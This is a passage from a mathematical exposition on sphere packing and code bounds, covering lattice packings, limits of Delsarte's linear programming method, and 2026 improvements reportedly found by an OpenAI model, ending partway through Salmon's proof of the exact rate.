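Lattices give still denser ball packings. A lattice is a set of centres closed under addition and subtraction, such as the points with whole-number coordinates. Klartag (2025) proved in *Lattice packing of spheres in high dimensions using a stochastically evolving ellipsoid* that, for some constant c > 0, there is a lattice packing of density at least cn² · 2^(−n) in every dimension n. Rogers obtained a factor proportional to n in 1947, and until 2023 later work improved only the constant in bounds that hold for all dimensions.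 Akshay Venkatesh raised the constant to 65,963 and gained an extra factor of ln ln n in a sparse sequence of dimensions.

*Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)* (Aubrun, 2026) explains the proof. An ellipsoid centred at the origin is called empty if it contains no lattice point other than the origin. A linear map that turns an empty ellipsoid into a ball also turns the lattice into one that gives a packing of density 2^(−n) times the ratio of the ellipsoid's volume to the volume per lattice point. So it is enough to find a lattice with a large empty ellipsoid. For a random lattice, a ball whose volume equals the volume per lattice point contains one nonzero lattice point on average. Nonzero lattice points come in opposite pairs, so the ball is empty with probability at least ½, which already gives density 2^(−n).

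Rogers stretched the ball into an ellipsoid determined by n short lattice vectors. Klartag instead lets the ellipsoid change shape at random, and whenever its surface reaches a lattice point, that point stays on the surface. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and each new pair of opposite contact points removes at most one. The process ends when none is left, with at least n(n + 1)/2 pairs on the surface. The number of points of a random lattice in a region is roughly proportional to the region's volume, so it is plausible that an ellipsoid with about n² contacts also has a volume of order n². Klartag proved that this can be achieved.

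The record improved again in 2026. Aubrun reports an AI-generated argument by Abuya, Gargava and Zhao for a density of order n² ln ln n · 2^(−n) in infinitely many dimensions. Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin (2026), in *A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings*, extended this result to every sufficiently large dimension. They use lattices with large cyclic symmetry, so each orbit of lattice points imposes only one condition on a symmetric ellipsoid. The factor ln ln n is still below 3 when n is one million.

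These lattice results do not carry over to spherical codes, for which the factor of (n ln n)/2 remains the best known. The shortest vectors of a lattice form a kissing configuration, but Jenssen and colleagues noted in 2018 that it was an open problem whether such configurations could reach even the greedy exponent. Venkatesh conjectured that for lattice packings the gain over 2^(−n) is at most a power of n, apart from logarithmic factors, which would mean that lattices cannot improve the exponent.

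### Limits on what Delsarte's program can prove

A better upper exponent might have been impossible with linear programming. Samorodnitsky (2004), in *On Linear Programming Bounds for Spherical Codes and Designs*, proved that every certificate, of any degree, gives a rate of at least

½ · (−½ ln(1 − s²)) + ½ · H(a₀(s)),

the average of the greedy rate and the direct 1978 rate. Delsarte's program alone can therefore never show that the greedy exponent is the true one.

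His proof starts from a certificate f with f₀ = 1, so the average of f over random pairs of points is 1. Since f is at most 0 below s, only inner products t between s and 1 can contribute positively to this average. Hence f(t)w(t), where w(t) is the density of t, must be at least 1 at some t₀ in that range. He then divides the Gegenbauer expansion of f into a low part, with the degrees whose Gegenbauer polynomials have their largest root clearly below s, and a high part with the remaining degrees.

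At least half of the value at t₀ comes from either the high part or the low part. For the low degrees, Gₖ(t)w(t) decreases as t goes from s to 1, so the low part times w is at least as large at s as at t₀. Since f(s) cannot be positive, if the low part gives at least half of the value at t₀, the high part must be negative at s and at least as large in absolute value as the low part. In either case, the high part times w has absolute value at least ½ at t₀ or at s.

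For high degrees, this requires a large f(1). Up to lower-order factors, |Gₖ(t)|w(t) is at most (1 − t²)^(n/4)/√dₖ, where dₖ is the dimension of the space of spherical harmonics of degree k. The coefficients of f are nonnegative and add up to f(1), so none of them can exceed f(1). So f(1) must be at least about √dₖ/(1 − s²)^(n/4), with k close to a₀(s)n. The factor √dₖ contributes half of the 1978 rate, and the factor 1/(1 − s²)^(n/4) contributes half of the greedy rate.

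The following rates are in nats per dimension. Salmon tabulates them to eight decimal places.

| Threshold s | Greedy lower bound | Samorodnitsky's limit on the program | 1978 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.0113 | 0.0176 |
| 0.25 | 0.0323 | 0.0581 | 0.0839 |
| 0.50 | 0.1438 | 0.2110 | 0.2779 |
| 0.75 | 0.4133 | 0.5242 | 0.6245 |
| 0.90 | 0.8304 | 0.9670 | 1.0826 |

So the program's true rate for kissing numbers could lie between 0.2110 and 0.2779. In 2006 Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger adapted the method to packings and showed that the Cohn–Elkies program cannot prove a density bound below 2^(−0.7786n), or −0.5397 nats per dimension.

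A solution of the dual program is a function that describes how often each distance occurs between centres, compared with completely random points. Torquato and Stillinger conjectured that in high dimensions every function that satisfies the dual constraints belongs to an actual packing. Packings of density 2^(−0.7786n) would then exist, which would be the first exponential improvement on 2^(−n). *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing* (Vanoni, Guo and Torquato, 2026) proved that the best of these functions match the best Cohn–Elkies bound exactly. If the conjecture holds for all of these functions, the Cohn–Elkies exponent is the true exponent of the packing problem.

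The evidence for the conjecture is limited, because the functions for which it has worked correspond to densities of 2^(−n) and about n · 2^(−n), and neither gives an exponential gain. In small dimensions the constraints on pairs are certainly not sufficient, as we saw for codes with three points on a circle.

### The numerical conjecture of 2020

Many coding theorists believed the classical exponents were the best linear programming could give. Barg and Jaffe computed Delsarte's bound for binary codes of length up to 1,000 and conjectured in 2001 that the 1977 rate was optimal for the method. Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues (2020), in *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap*, found evidence against the corresponding belief for packings. Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli had discovered that the Cohn–Elkies program is equivalent to a problem in conformal field theory, a branch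 of theoretical physics. Numerical techniques developed for that problem let Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues compute nearly optimal functions in far higher dimensions than before.

Extrapolating from these values, they conjectured that the best Cohn–Elkies bound decreases like 2^(−0.6044n), compared with 2^(−0.5991n) for the 1978 bound. The difference is only 0.0037 nats per dimension, but it amounts to a factor of about 40 in 1,000 dimensions and exceeds Zargar's factor of e beyond about 270 dimensions. They had no proof or heuristic derivation, but they estimated the extrapolation error carefully. Much more speculatively, they proposed an exact form for the bound, (e/(2π))^(n/2), whose rate is −½ ln(2π/e) = −0.4189 nats.

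The same computations indicate that the Cohn–Elkies bound is almost never exact. The optimal function determines the average number of contacts per ball that a packing would need to meet the bound. This number exceeds the upper bound on the kissing number in every dimension up to 250 except 1, 2, 8, 24, 180, 181 and 192. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues do not expect the Cohn–Elkies bound to be exact in dimensions 180, 181 or 192 either.

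They noted that their result also cast doubt on Barg and Jaffe's conjecture, since the 1977 bound is the binary counterpart of the 1978 bound. Both doubts were justified, as OpenAI proved the exact form of the packing conjecture in 2026 and the binary exponent fell the same year.

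## The 2026 improvement: a subspace attached to each point

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal AI model had found. One of them lowers the exponent in the 1977 bound for binary codes at every relative distance between 0 and 1/2, and in the 1978 bound for spherical codes at every threshold between 0 and 1. The proof still uses Delsarte's linear program, but it builds the certificate by attaching to each point of the sphere a subspace whose dimension grows exponentially with n, instead of the single vector used in the old proof.

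### From a vector to a subspace

The one-vector proof of the 1978 bound counts nearly orthogonal vectors in D dimensions. At most D nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in that space, but at most D/d subspaces of dimension d can be. If the proof still works with a d-dimensional subspace attached to each point, the bound falls by a factor of about d.

OpenAI builds the subspace for a point x from the unit vectors orthogonal to x, which form a sphere one dimension lower. Let E(x) be the space of spherical harmonics of degree k on that sphere, and let d be the dimension of E(x). For k = 0, E(x) contains only the constants, and the construction reduces to the old one. For k = 1, it consists of the linear functions, so d = n − 1. In 1,000 dimensions, k = 2 gives d = 499,499.

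On an ordinary sphere with x at the north pole, the directions orthogonal to x form a circle, labeled by longitude φ, and E(x) consists of the linear combinations of cos kφ and sin kφ. For i ≥ k, the harmonics of degree i on the whole sphere include exactly one pair with this dependence on longitude, consisting of a function of latitude times cos kφ and the same function times sin kφ. Likewise, in n dimensions, every space of harmonics of degree i ≥ k contains exactly one copy of E(x), obtained by multiplying the harmonics in E(x) by a fixed function of the inner product with x.

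Let L be a degree above k, and let V be the direct sum of the harmonic spaces of degrees k to L, which has dimension D = dₖ + … + d_L. Combining the copies of E(x) in these spaces, with positive weights that come from an eigenvector as before, gives a d-dimensional subspace S(x) of V. A rotation that carries x to y also carries S(x) to S(y).

Bachoc and Vallentin's bounds for triples also use harmonics on the directions orthogonal to a point, but they keep that point fixed. If the subspace moves with the code point instead, the method only has to compare pairs of points.

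### The bound from overlapping projections

Let P(x) be the orthogonal projection of V onto S(x), and measure the overlap of two subspaces by

K(x, y) = tr(P(x)P(y)),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If we choose an orthonormal basis of each subspace, K(x, y) is the sum of the squared inner products between the two bases. It is therefore never negative, and K(x, x) = d. Since rotations move the subspaces along with the points, K(x, y) depends only on ⟨x, y⟩.

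Suppose for now that (⟨x, y⟩ − Λ)K(x, y) is positive-definite for some number Λ > s. The argument is then the same as in the one-vector proof. For a code of N points with threshold s, the sum of (⟨x, y⟩ − s)K(x, y) over all ordered pairs is at most N(1 − s)d and at least (Λ − s)ΣK(x, y).

Only the estimate of ΣK(x, y) has to change. Let M be the sum of the projections P(x) over the code. Then ΣK(x, y) = tr(M²), the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of M. These are D numbers that add up to tr(M) = Nd, so their squares add up to at least N²d²/D. Combining the two estimates gives

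(Λ − s)N²d²/D ≤ N(1 − s)d,

and therefore

N ≤ (1 − s)/(Λ − s) · D/d.

With d = 1 this is the bound from the one-vector proof.

The assumption still needs justification. In the one-vector proof, it followed from Schur's theorem because the function was a product of two positive-definite functions. Barg points out that this factorisation has no counterpart for k > 0. OpenAI instead writes the function as an inner product of two objects, one determined by x and one by y.

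For a vector u in V, let x ⊗ u denote the list (x₁u, …, xₙu) of n vectors, where x₁, …, xₙ are the coordinates of x. The proof needs a linear map B from V to such lists that preserves inner products and satisfies

⟨x ⊗ u, Bv⟩ = √Λ ⟨u, v⟩ for every u in S(x) and every v in V.

To construct B, OpenAI multiplies a harmonic by each of the n coordinate functions in turn, keeps the parts whose degree is one higher or one lower, and rescales them with the eigenvector's weights. Then let Θ(x) be the map that takes v to x ⊗ P(x)v − √Λ BP(x)v. We write these maps as matrices and take the sum of the products of corresponding entries as their inner product. Expanding gives four terms:

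⟨Θ(x), Θ(y)⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩K − ΛK − ΛK + ΛK = (⟨x, y⟩ − Λ)K(x, y).

A function of this form is positive-definite because its weighted sum over pairs of points is the squared length of a weighted sum of the Θ(x).

### Still an ordinary Delsarte certificate

Although the proof uses very large spaces, it ends with a polynomial in one variable. Write K(t) for the value of K(x, y) when ⟨x, y⟩ = t, and let

F(t) = (t − s)K(t).

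This polynomial has degree at most 2L + 1 and meets Delsarte's conditions. It is at most 0 for t ≤ s because K is nonnegative. It equals (t − Λ)K + (Λ − s)K, so it is positive-definite, meaning its Gegenbauer coefficients are nonnegative. Its average F₀ over random pairs of points is at least (Λ − s)d²/D, by the same eigenvalue estimate applied to the average projection. Since F(1) = (1 − s)d, Delsarte's bound F(1)/F₀ is no larger than the bound above.

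So the improved certificates were always available in Delsarte's program. Barg explains why earlier searches missed them. In 2008 he and Nogin looked for the best certificate of the form (t − s)g(t)², with a single polynomial g, and arrived at the Christoffel–Darboux kernel of the classical proof. The new certificate is t − s times a sum of d² squares. For k ≥ 1, none of these squares depends only on the distance between the points, so none gives a certificate by itself.

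### The rate

A larger subspace lowers Λ. In the one-vector proof, Λ was the largest eigenvalue of a tridiagonal matrix with entries aᵢ next to the diagonal. For general k, the matrix covers degrees k to L, and each aᵢ acquires the factor

(i − k + 1)(i + k + n − 2) / ((i + 1)(i + n − 2)),

which is below 1 when k > 0. Now let k/n tend to b and L/n tend to a, with a > b ≥ 0. The limit of Λ is

2√(a(1 + a))/(1 + 2a) · (1 − b(1 + b)/(a(1 + a))).

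The first factor is the old eigenvalue and the second is the loss caused by b. Multiplied out, the condition Λ > s reads

2(a − b)(1 + a + b) / ((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))) > s.

The dimensions D and d grow at the rates H(a) and H(b), where H is the function in the 1978 bound. So whenever the condition holds, the rate at threshold s is at most H(a) − H(b) nats per dimension.

Take s = 0.454, the threshold to which the 1978 proof reduces all larger ones. With b = 0 we need a = 0.0612, and the rate is 0.2339. With b = 0.002 we need a ≈ 0.0656. This raises H(a) to 0.2464, but we now subtract H(0.002) = 0.0144, so the rate falls to about 0.2320. The best choice, b ≈ 0.0026, gives a rate of 0.2319.

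A small positive b helps at every threshold. To first order, raising b from 0 means raising a from a₀(s) by 2b/√(1 − s²). This adds cb to H(a), where

c = (2/√(1 − s²)) · ln((1 + a₀(s))/a₀(s)).

The term we subtract, H(b), is about b ln(1/b) + b. Since ln(1/b) exceeds any constant once b is small enough, H(b) then exceeds the increase of about cb. By the same estimate, the best b and the resulting gain are both near e^(−c). At s = 0.454, c is 6.4 and the estimated gain is 0.0017, a little below the true gain of 0.0020.

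Near 90° the gain is much smaller. At s = 0.1, c is 12.0, and the rate of 0.0176 falls by about 0.000006. At that rate, it takes roughly 170,000 dimensions to lower the bound by a factor of e.

As a tends to infinity, with b as large as the condition allows, b/a tends to √(1 − s) and the rate tends to ½ ln(1/(1 − s)), which is Rankin's rate. So the same family of certificates gives the direct 1978 bound at one end and Rankin's bound at the other. OpenAI proved that the minimum always occurs strictly between the two ends. The improvement also holds after the cap reduction, since we can apply the new bound at whatever smaller threshold was best for the 1978 bound.

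For the kissing number, the new formula gives a better bound when applied directly at s = 0.5 than when we first pass to the cap at 0.454. With b = 0.004 and a ≈ 0.0864, the direct bound is 0.2754 nats, or 0.3973 bits, compared with 0.276 nats using the cap.

### More rows

When we multiply a harmonic of degree i by each coordinate function, the resulting list of n functions has parts of degree i + 1 and i − 1. Lists of this kind also contain a third component, which consists of tensors (arrays of numbers with several indices) of a more complicated symmetry type and does not correspond to functions on the sphere. The loss in Λ occurs because the construction so far discards every step that leads to this third component.

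The standard notation for a symmetry type is a Young diagram, made of rows of boxes. Harmonics of degree i correspond to a single row of i boxes, and the discarded component to a row of i boxes with one more box below it. To recover part of the loss, OpenAI adds spaces whose diagrams have two rows, of i and j boxes, with i ≥ k ≥ j. Each of these spaces again contains exactly one copy of E(x), and the tridiagonal matrix becomes the matrix of a two-dimensional grid.

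Let the row lengths divided by n tend to a₁ and a₂, with a₁ > b > a₂ ≥ 0, and put

q(u) = √(u(1 + u))/(1 + 2u), x₁ = a₁(1 + a₁), x₂ = a₂(1 + a₂), y = b(1 + b).

The condition is now

2[(x₁ − y)q(a₁) + (y − x₂)q(a₂)] / (x₁ − x₂) > s,

and the rate is H(a₁) + H(a₂) − H(b). With a₂ = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula, because q(0) = 0. Opening the second row slightly always helps. If x₂ = τ² for a small τ, the left side of the condition rises by an amount proportional to τ, while H(a₂) adds only about 2τ² ln(1/τ) to the rate.

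The subspace itself can also have a more complicated symmetry type. With r rows for the subspace and r + 1 for the surrounding spaces, the lengths must alternate:

a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > … > b_r > a_{r+1} ≥ 0.

The rate is ΣH(a_ℓ) − ΣH(b_m), and the eigenvalue is 2ΣR_ℓ q(a_ℓ). The weights R_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. They are given by R_ℓ = ∏_m (x_ℓ − y_m) / ∏_{j≠ℓ} (x_ℓ − x_j), where x_ℓ = a_ℓ(1 + a_ℓ) and y_m = b_m(1 + b_m). The case r = 0 is the direct 1978 bound, and OpenAI proved that each further level gives a strictly smaller exponent at every threshold.

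In that last proof, improving each choice of lengths does not show that the optimum improves, because a₁ and b₁ can grow without limit together while H(a₁) − H(b₁) stays bounded. In this limit the top pair contributes ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) to the rate, and the remaining rows give the bound for a smaller threshold t. This is exactly the cap reduction, so the hierarchy contains it as a limiting case.

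For the kissing number, a₁ ≈ 0.0899, b ≈ 0.0065 and a₂ ≈ 0.0004 give a rate of 0.39663 bits. OpenAI reports 0.39661 bits (0.2749 nats) for r = 2, compared with 0.40094 bits (0.2779 nats) for the 1978 bound. In 1,000 dimensions, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 20, ignoring lower-order factors. This closes about 2% of the gap between the 1978 rate and the greedy rate of 0.1438 nats. The hierarchy also lowers the upper bound on the density of ball packings to 2^(−0.6044n), the value conjectured in 2020 for the Cohn–Elkies program.

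### How the model found the proof

Murtagh reports in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* that the model was an internal version of Astra, which was unreleased at the time of the announcement. According to OpenAI, the text the model generated to solve all ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step of a proof. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and attributes the arguments to the model.

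OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, written by an AI model that had read the original reasoning, describes two early attempts on binary codes that used simpler methods. For codes whose words differ in at least a fraction ½ − ε of their places, with ε small, these attempts gave upper bounds on the rate proportional to ε, while the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound is proportional to ε². The next attempt was to attach a larger space to each code word.

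For binary words, the space of degree k consists of all ways to assign a number to each set of k positions such that, for every set of k − 1 positions, the numbers on the k-sets containing it add up to zero. Its dimension is C(n, k) − C(n, k − 1). For k = 1 it contains the lists of n numbers with sum zero, so d = n − 1. Guided by known formulas for orthogonal polynomials, the model first took the entries next to the diagonal of the matrix to be

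√((j − k + 1)(n − j − k)) / n.

This is wrong, for example, when n = 8, k = 1 and the degrees run from 1 to 7. The largest eigenvalue would then be 3/4, with D = 254 and d = 7. For words that differ in at least two places, s = 1/2, and the bound would be 2 · 254/7 = 508/7, or about 72.6. But there are 128 words of length 8 with an even number of ones, and any two of them differ in at least two places.

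The correct entries are

(j − k + 1)(n − j − k) / (n√((j + 1)(n − j))).

In the same example the largest eigenvalue is now 0.5693 and the bound is 261.8, which is consistent with the 128 words. The two formulas agree for k = 0, so the classical proof does not show which one to generalise.

Barg shows that the wrong matrix represents multiplication by the inner product with x, restricted to the copies of the attached space. This is the most natural generalisation of the old matrix, but it does not yield a certificate. Its largest eigenvalue exceeds that of the valid matrix, and Barg suggests that narrowing this gap might improve the bound further.

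With the correct matrix, the rate of a binary code is at most h(a) − h(b) bits, where h is the binary entropy, whenever 0 ≤ b < a ≤ ½ and

2(a − b)(1 − a − b)/√(a(1 − a)) > 1 − 2δ.

At δ = 4/13, for example, a = 1/25 and b = 1/1500 satisfy the condition and give 0.2343 bits, compared with 0.2352 in 1977. In Barg's table, the first 1977 bound falls from 0.3546 to 0.3504 at δ = 0.25 and from 0.025266 to 0.025257 at δ = 0.45. Barg notes that the computations that had suggested the 1977 bound was optimal were not precise enough to detect a change of this size.

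This formula does not improve on the second 1977 bound at every distance. At δ = 0.1 it gives about 0.700, while the second bound gives 0.693. For such distances, OpenAI works with words that have a fixed number of ones. Each word splits the positions into those with ones and those with zeros, and the attached space combines harmonics on the two parts. For small positive degrees, the gain again exceeds the loss, for the same logarithmic reason as on the sphere. The smaller of the two new bounds is strictly below both 1977 bounds at every relative distance between 0 and ½.

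### A concurrent proof through quantum channels

Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, improved the binary bounds at the same time without using a certificate. They treat the code as a set of messages sent over a noisy channel. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can transmit messages reliably. If every code with relative distance δ can be decoded over a given channel, no such code can have a rate above that channel's capacity.

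Alrabiah and Guruswami use channels that turn each bit into one of two quantum states. To recover the message, the receiver uses the "pretty good measurement", the quantum counterpart of guessing a message at random according to its probability given what arrived. Let p be the probability that this measurement gets a bit wrong when the bit is sent alone and both values are equally likely. They prove that if p < δ, the rate of the code is at most the channel's capacity, up to a term of order 1/√n.

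The main step of the proof bounds the probability of a wrong answer. When the receiver applies the measurement to a whole code word, each bit of the answer is wrong with probability at most p, so the expected number of wrong bits is at most pn. A wrong answer is a different code word, so it has at least δn wrong bits. The answer is therefore wrong with probability at most p/δ, which is below 1, and the receiver recovers the whole word with a probability that does not tend to zero. But at rates above capacity, by a standard theorem, the probability of success must tend to zero.

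Finding a better bound thus means finding a better channel. A channel that erases bits gives the Plotkin bound, and one that flips them gives the Elias bound, which is the best bound this theorem can give for any channel with classical output. The first 1977 bound comes from a channel that sends each bit as a superposition of the right and the wrong value, with amplitudes √(1 − p) and √p. If the channel also flips the bit with some probability and discards the record of whether it did, the bound becomes strictly smaller at every δ. A further modification recovers the second 1977 bound, and adding random flips improves that bound at every δ too.

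### Why the two proofs agree

The simpler of OpenAI's two binary bounds is the same function of δ as the bound Alrabiah and Guruswami obtain from the channel with random flips. Barg verified this by a change of variables, then explained it by identifying the subspaces in the quantum proof.

Averaged over all messages, the output of n uses of the channel is a quantum state that lies almost entirely in a subspace of dimension about 2^(h(a)n). This subspace is built from the same functions on binary words as OpenAI's space V. The output for one code word lies almost entirely in a smaller subspace, of dimension about 2^(h(b)n), which changes with the code word as S(x) changes with x. The capacity is h(a) − h(b), which is 1/n times the logarithm of the ratio of the two dimensions. When the error probability equals δ, a and b also satisfy OpenAI's condition with equality.

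The random flips in the channel therefore play the same role as the harmonics of positive degree. Without them, the output for a code word is a single vector and b = 0, as in the classical proof. At the other end of the family, a = ½ gives the Elias bound, just as the end of the spherical family gives Rankin's bound. For δ up to about 0.074, a = ½ is the best choice, so the formula does not improve on the Elias bound in that range.

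The proofs differ in how they show that the subspaces cannot overlap too much. OpenAI's argument is exact for every n and produces a certificate, while the quantum argument is probabilistic and gives a result only for large n. Barg cautions that a better channel would not automatically give a better certificate, because the channel argument does not provide a function that is at most 0 at all permitted distances.

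The binary exponent fell again within the month. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, added two-row symmetry types to the binary construction, much as OpenAI had done on the sphere. Their formula is strictly smaller at every relative distance than the one the two earlier proofs share. They also proved that OpenAI's combined binary bound is always at least as strong as Alrabiah and Guruswami's best one. In September, Akhiiarov, Boyvalenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes*, used a 1971 inequality of Levenshtein's to sharpen OpenAI's bound for words with a fixed number of ones. When the words have ones in a fifth of their places and any two differ in at least a tenth of their places, the bound falls from 0.4204 to 0.4145 bits.

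## The exact growth rate of Delsarte's bound

Each extra row in the 2026 hierarchy lowers the exponent. That raises the question of where these exponents end up, and whether a certificate of some other shape could go lower still. OpenAI settled both points for ball packings in August 2026. The best bound that the Cohn–Elkies program can prove on the density of a packing is

(e/(2π))^(n/2) = 2^(−0.6044n),

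up to lower-order factors, compared with 2^(−0.5991n) in 1978. Two months later Salmon found the corresponding formula for Delsarte's program on the sphere.

### Ball packings: from density to a radius

A Cohn–Elkies certificate f is at most 0 at distance 1 and beyond, it is positive-definite, and its integral is positive. Averaging f over rotations changes none of this, so we may assume that f(x) depends only on |x|. Its Fourier transform is then

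f̂(y) = ∫ f(x) cos(2π⟨x, y⟩) dx.

By Bochner's theorem, f is positive-definite exactly when f̂ is nowhere negative, and f̂(0) is the integral of f. Now put

R = (f(0)/f̂(0))^(1/n).

The density bound becomes v(R/2)ⁿ, where v is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. This is the volume of a ball of radius R/2, so a certificate with a smaller R gives a better bound.

To see how small R can be, stretch f to h(x) = f(x/R). This makes h and its transform ĥ equal at the origin. Their difference g = ĥ − h has three useful properties:

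- g equals minus its own Fourier transform, because transforming twice gives back the original function;
- g(0) = 0, so the integral of g, which is −g(0), is also 0;
- g(x) ≥ 0 whenever |x| ≥ R, because there ĥ ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0.

The mass of g is the integral of |g|. Since the integral of g is 0, the negative part of g has half of this mass, and that half lies entirely within distance R of the origin.

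OpenAI proved that g cannot be so concentrated if R is too small. If a radial function equals plus or minus its own Fourier transform and vanishes at the origin, then for every c below 1/π, the ball of radius c√n contains only an exponentially small share of its mass. So R is at least about √n/π for every certificate. For large n, v is about (2πe/n)^(n/2), so v(R/2)ⁿ is at least about (e/(2π))^(n/2).

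The constant 1/π comes from the Mellin transform, which is a Fourier transform in the logarithm of the radius. For a function g scaled to have total mass 1, the Mellin transform Z is analytic on a strip of complex frequencies. Because g has total mass 1, |Z| is at most 1 on one edge of the strip. On the opposite edge, the Fourier symmetry of g gives Z in terms of its values on the first edge, multiplied by a quotient of gamma functions that depends on c. Inside the strip, ln|Z| is at most a weighted average of the bounds on the two edges. Close to the edge where |Z| ≤ 1, this average has the sign of ln(π²c²), which is negative exactly when c is below 1/π. Z is then exponentially small along a whole line, and inverting the transform shows that the mass within radius c√n is also exponentially small.

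According to OpenAI's notes on how the proof came together, the model first estimated the negative mass with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This simpler approach reached only R ≈ √n/(2√π), which corresponds to a density of 2^(−0.7786n), the limit that Torquato and Stillinger had found in 2006. It falls short because Cauchy–Schwarz accounts for the overall size of g but not for where its negative part lies.

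### A certificate that reaches the limit

The other half of the proof constructs certificates with R close to √n/π. It starts from the Gaussian e^(−π|x|²), which equals its own Fourier transform. Multiplying the Gaussian by suitable polynomials of low degree gives functions that stop changing sign near √(n/(2π)), or about 0.40√n. That radius gives a density bound of only 2^(−0.279n).

OpenAI moved the last sign change inwards by mixing the function with rescaled copies of itself in a way that preserves the Fourier symmetry. Stronger mixing moves the sign change further in, but it also weakens the Mellin transform's decay at high frequencies, which the function needs to stay smooth. The strongest mixing that the decay allows moves the sign change inwards by a factor of √(2/π), reducing its radius from √(n/(2π)) to √n/π.

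At that extreme no decay remains, so the limiting function is unusable. OpenAI therefore mixed slightly less and added a small contribution from copies on a very different scale, which restores the decay at every frequency. The radius can then come as close to √n/π as we like. This confirms the formula that Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues proposed in 2020 on numerical evidence.

In September, Salmon (2026) extended the mass argument to binary words in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π*. Functions on binary words have their own transform, built from Krawtchouk polynomials, and here too a function that equals plus or minus its transform cannot concentrate near the origin. Delsarte's bound on the rate is therefore exactly half a bit per place when words differ in a fraction ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.182 of their places. This result determined one point on the binary curve,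 and the October paper determined the rest, along with the curve for the sphere.

### Salmon's formula for the sphere

The formula uses a parameter κ between 0 and 1 and the two complete elliptic integrals

K = ∫₀^(π/2) dφ / √(1 − κ² sin²φ) and E = ∫₀^(π/2) √(1 − κ² sin²φ) dφ.

The integral E is a quarter of the perimeter of an ellipse with half-axes 1 and κ′, where κ′ = √(1 − κ²). Write K′ and E′ for the same two integrals with κ′ in place of κ. Each κ then gives one threshold and the rate of Delsarte's bound at that threshold:

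s = (K − E) / (κK),

rate = ½ + ½ ln(K/π) + ¼ ln κ + K((1 + κ²)K′ − 2E′) / (2π) nats per dimension.

As κ increases from 0 to 1, s also increases from 0 to 1, so the formula covers every angle below 90°. Salmon proved that the best bound over certificates of any degree grows at exactly this rate.

For the kissing number we need s = 0.5, which happens at κ ≈ 0.8592. There K ≈ 2.1360, E ≈ 1.2184, K′ ≈ 1.6921 and E′ ≈ 1.4623, and the four terms of the rate are

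0.5 − 0.1929 − 0.0379 + 0.0057 = 0.2749.

The rates below are in nats per dimension. The last column gives the share of the gap between the 1978 bound and the greedy bound that the exact value closes.

| Threshold s | Greedy lower bound | 1978 upper bound | Exact rate of Delsarte's bound | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00503 | 0.01760 | 0.01759 | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 0.03227 | 0.08394 | 0.08371 | 0.4% |
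| 0.50 | 0.14384 | 0.27791 | 0.27490 | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.83037 | 1.08263 | 1.07893 | 1.5% |

The 1978 bound was therefore already close to the best the method can give. For the kissing number, OpenAI's hierarchy achieves almost all of the possible improvement by its second level.

Near 90° there was even less to gain. For small s, the 1978 rate and the exact rate both behave like

(s²/2) ln(2/s) + s²/4,

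and they differ only in terms of higher order. The greedy rate behaves like s²/2. The ratio of the upper to the lower rate therefore grows like ln(2/s), and no certificate can remove this logarithm or even reduce its coefficient.

As s tends to 1, the exact rate approaches ½ ln(1/(1 − s)) − 0.0724, which is Rankin's rate minus a constant. The corresponding constant in the 1978 bound is 0.0687. Subtracting ½ ln(2/(1 − s)) from the exact rate, as in the transfer from codes to packings, leaves −0.4189 nats, or −0.6044 bits, so the spherical formula gives the Cohn–Elkies exponent in the small-angle limit.

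### Why no certificate does better

Salmon's proof of the lower bound again depends on where a function's mass lies. Take a certificate f for threshold s with f₀ = 1, so that the bound it proves is f(1). Let M be the average of |f(t)|, where t is the inner product of a random pair of points. The average of f is 1, so its positive part has average (M + 1)/2, which is more than half of M. Since f can be positive only for t above s, more than half of its mass lies in that range, where the inner product of a random pair falls with exponentially small probability.

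To find how large f(1) must be to make this possible, let T(λ) be the average of f(t)e^(nλt) over random pairs, where λ = p + iq is a complex number. Then consider

u(λ) = (1/n) ln(|T(λ)|/M).

Two ceilings limit u. The size of e^(nλt) is at most e^(n|p|), because t lies between −1 and 1, and this gives the mass ceiling

u(λ) ≤ |p|.

The other ceiling comes from the Gegenbauer coefficients of f, which are nonnegative and add up to f(1). So |T(λ)| is at most f(1) times the largest value that the same average takes for a single Gegenbauer polynomial. Put r = (1/n) ln(f(1)/M), which is at most the rate of the bound, since M ≥ 1. In the limit of large n this gives the coefficient ceiling

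u(λ) ≤ r + Θ(λ), with Θ(λ) = ½(Re w − 1 − ln|(1 + w)/2|) and w = √(1 + 4λ²),

where the square root has a positive real part. On the imaginary axis the mass ceiling is 0, while Θ(iq) equals −½(1 + ln|q|) once |q| ≥ ½. The coefficient ceiling is thus the lower one far from the origin.

These two ceilings alone would show only that the rate of Delsarte's bound is at least the greedy rate, which already follows from the existence of codes of that size. We get a stronger result because T is analytic, so the logarithm of its absolute value is subharmonic. This means that its value at any point is at most its average over any circle around that point. On a line, the corresponding functions are the convex ones. A convex function that stays below two crossing curves has to pass underneath the crossing point, because the lower of the two curves has an upward-pointing corner there. Similarly, u must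 stay below the largest subharmonic function V that fits under both ceilings. Finding V is an obstacle problem, a standard type of problem in potential theory.

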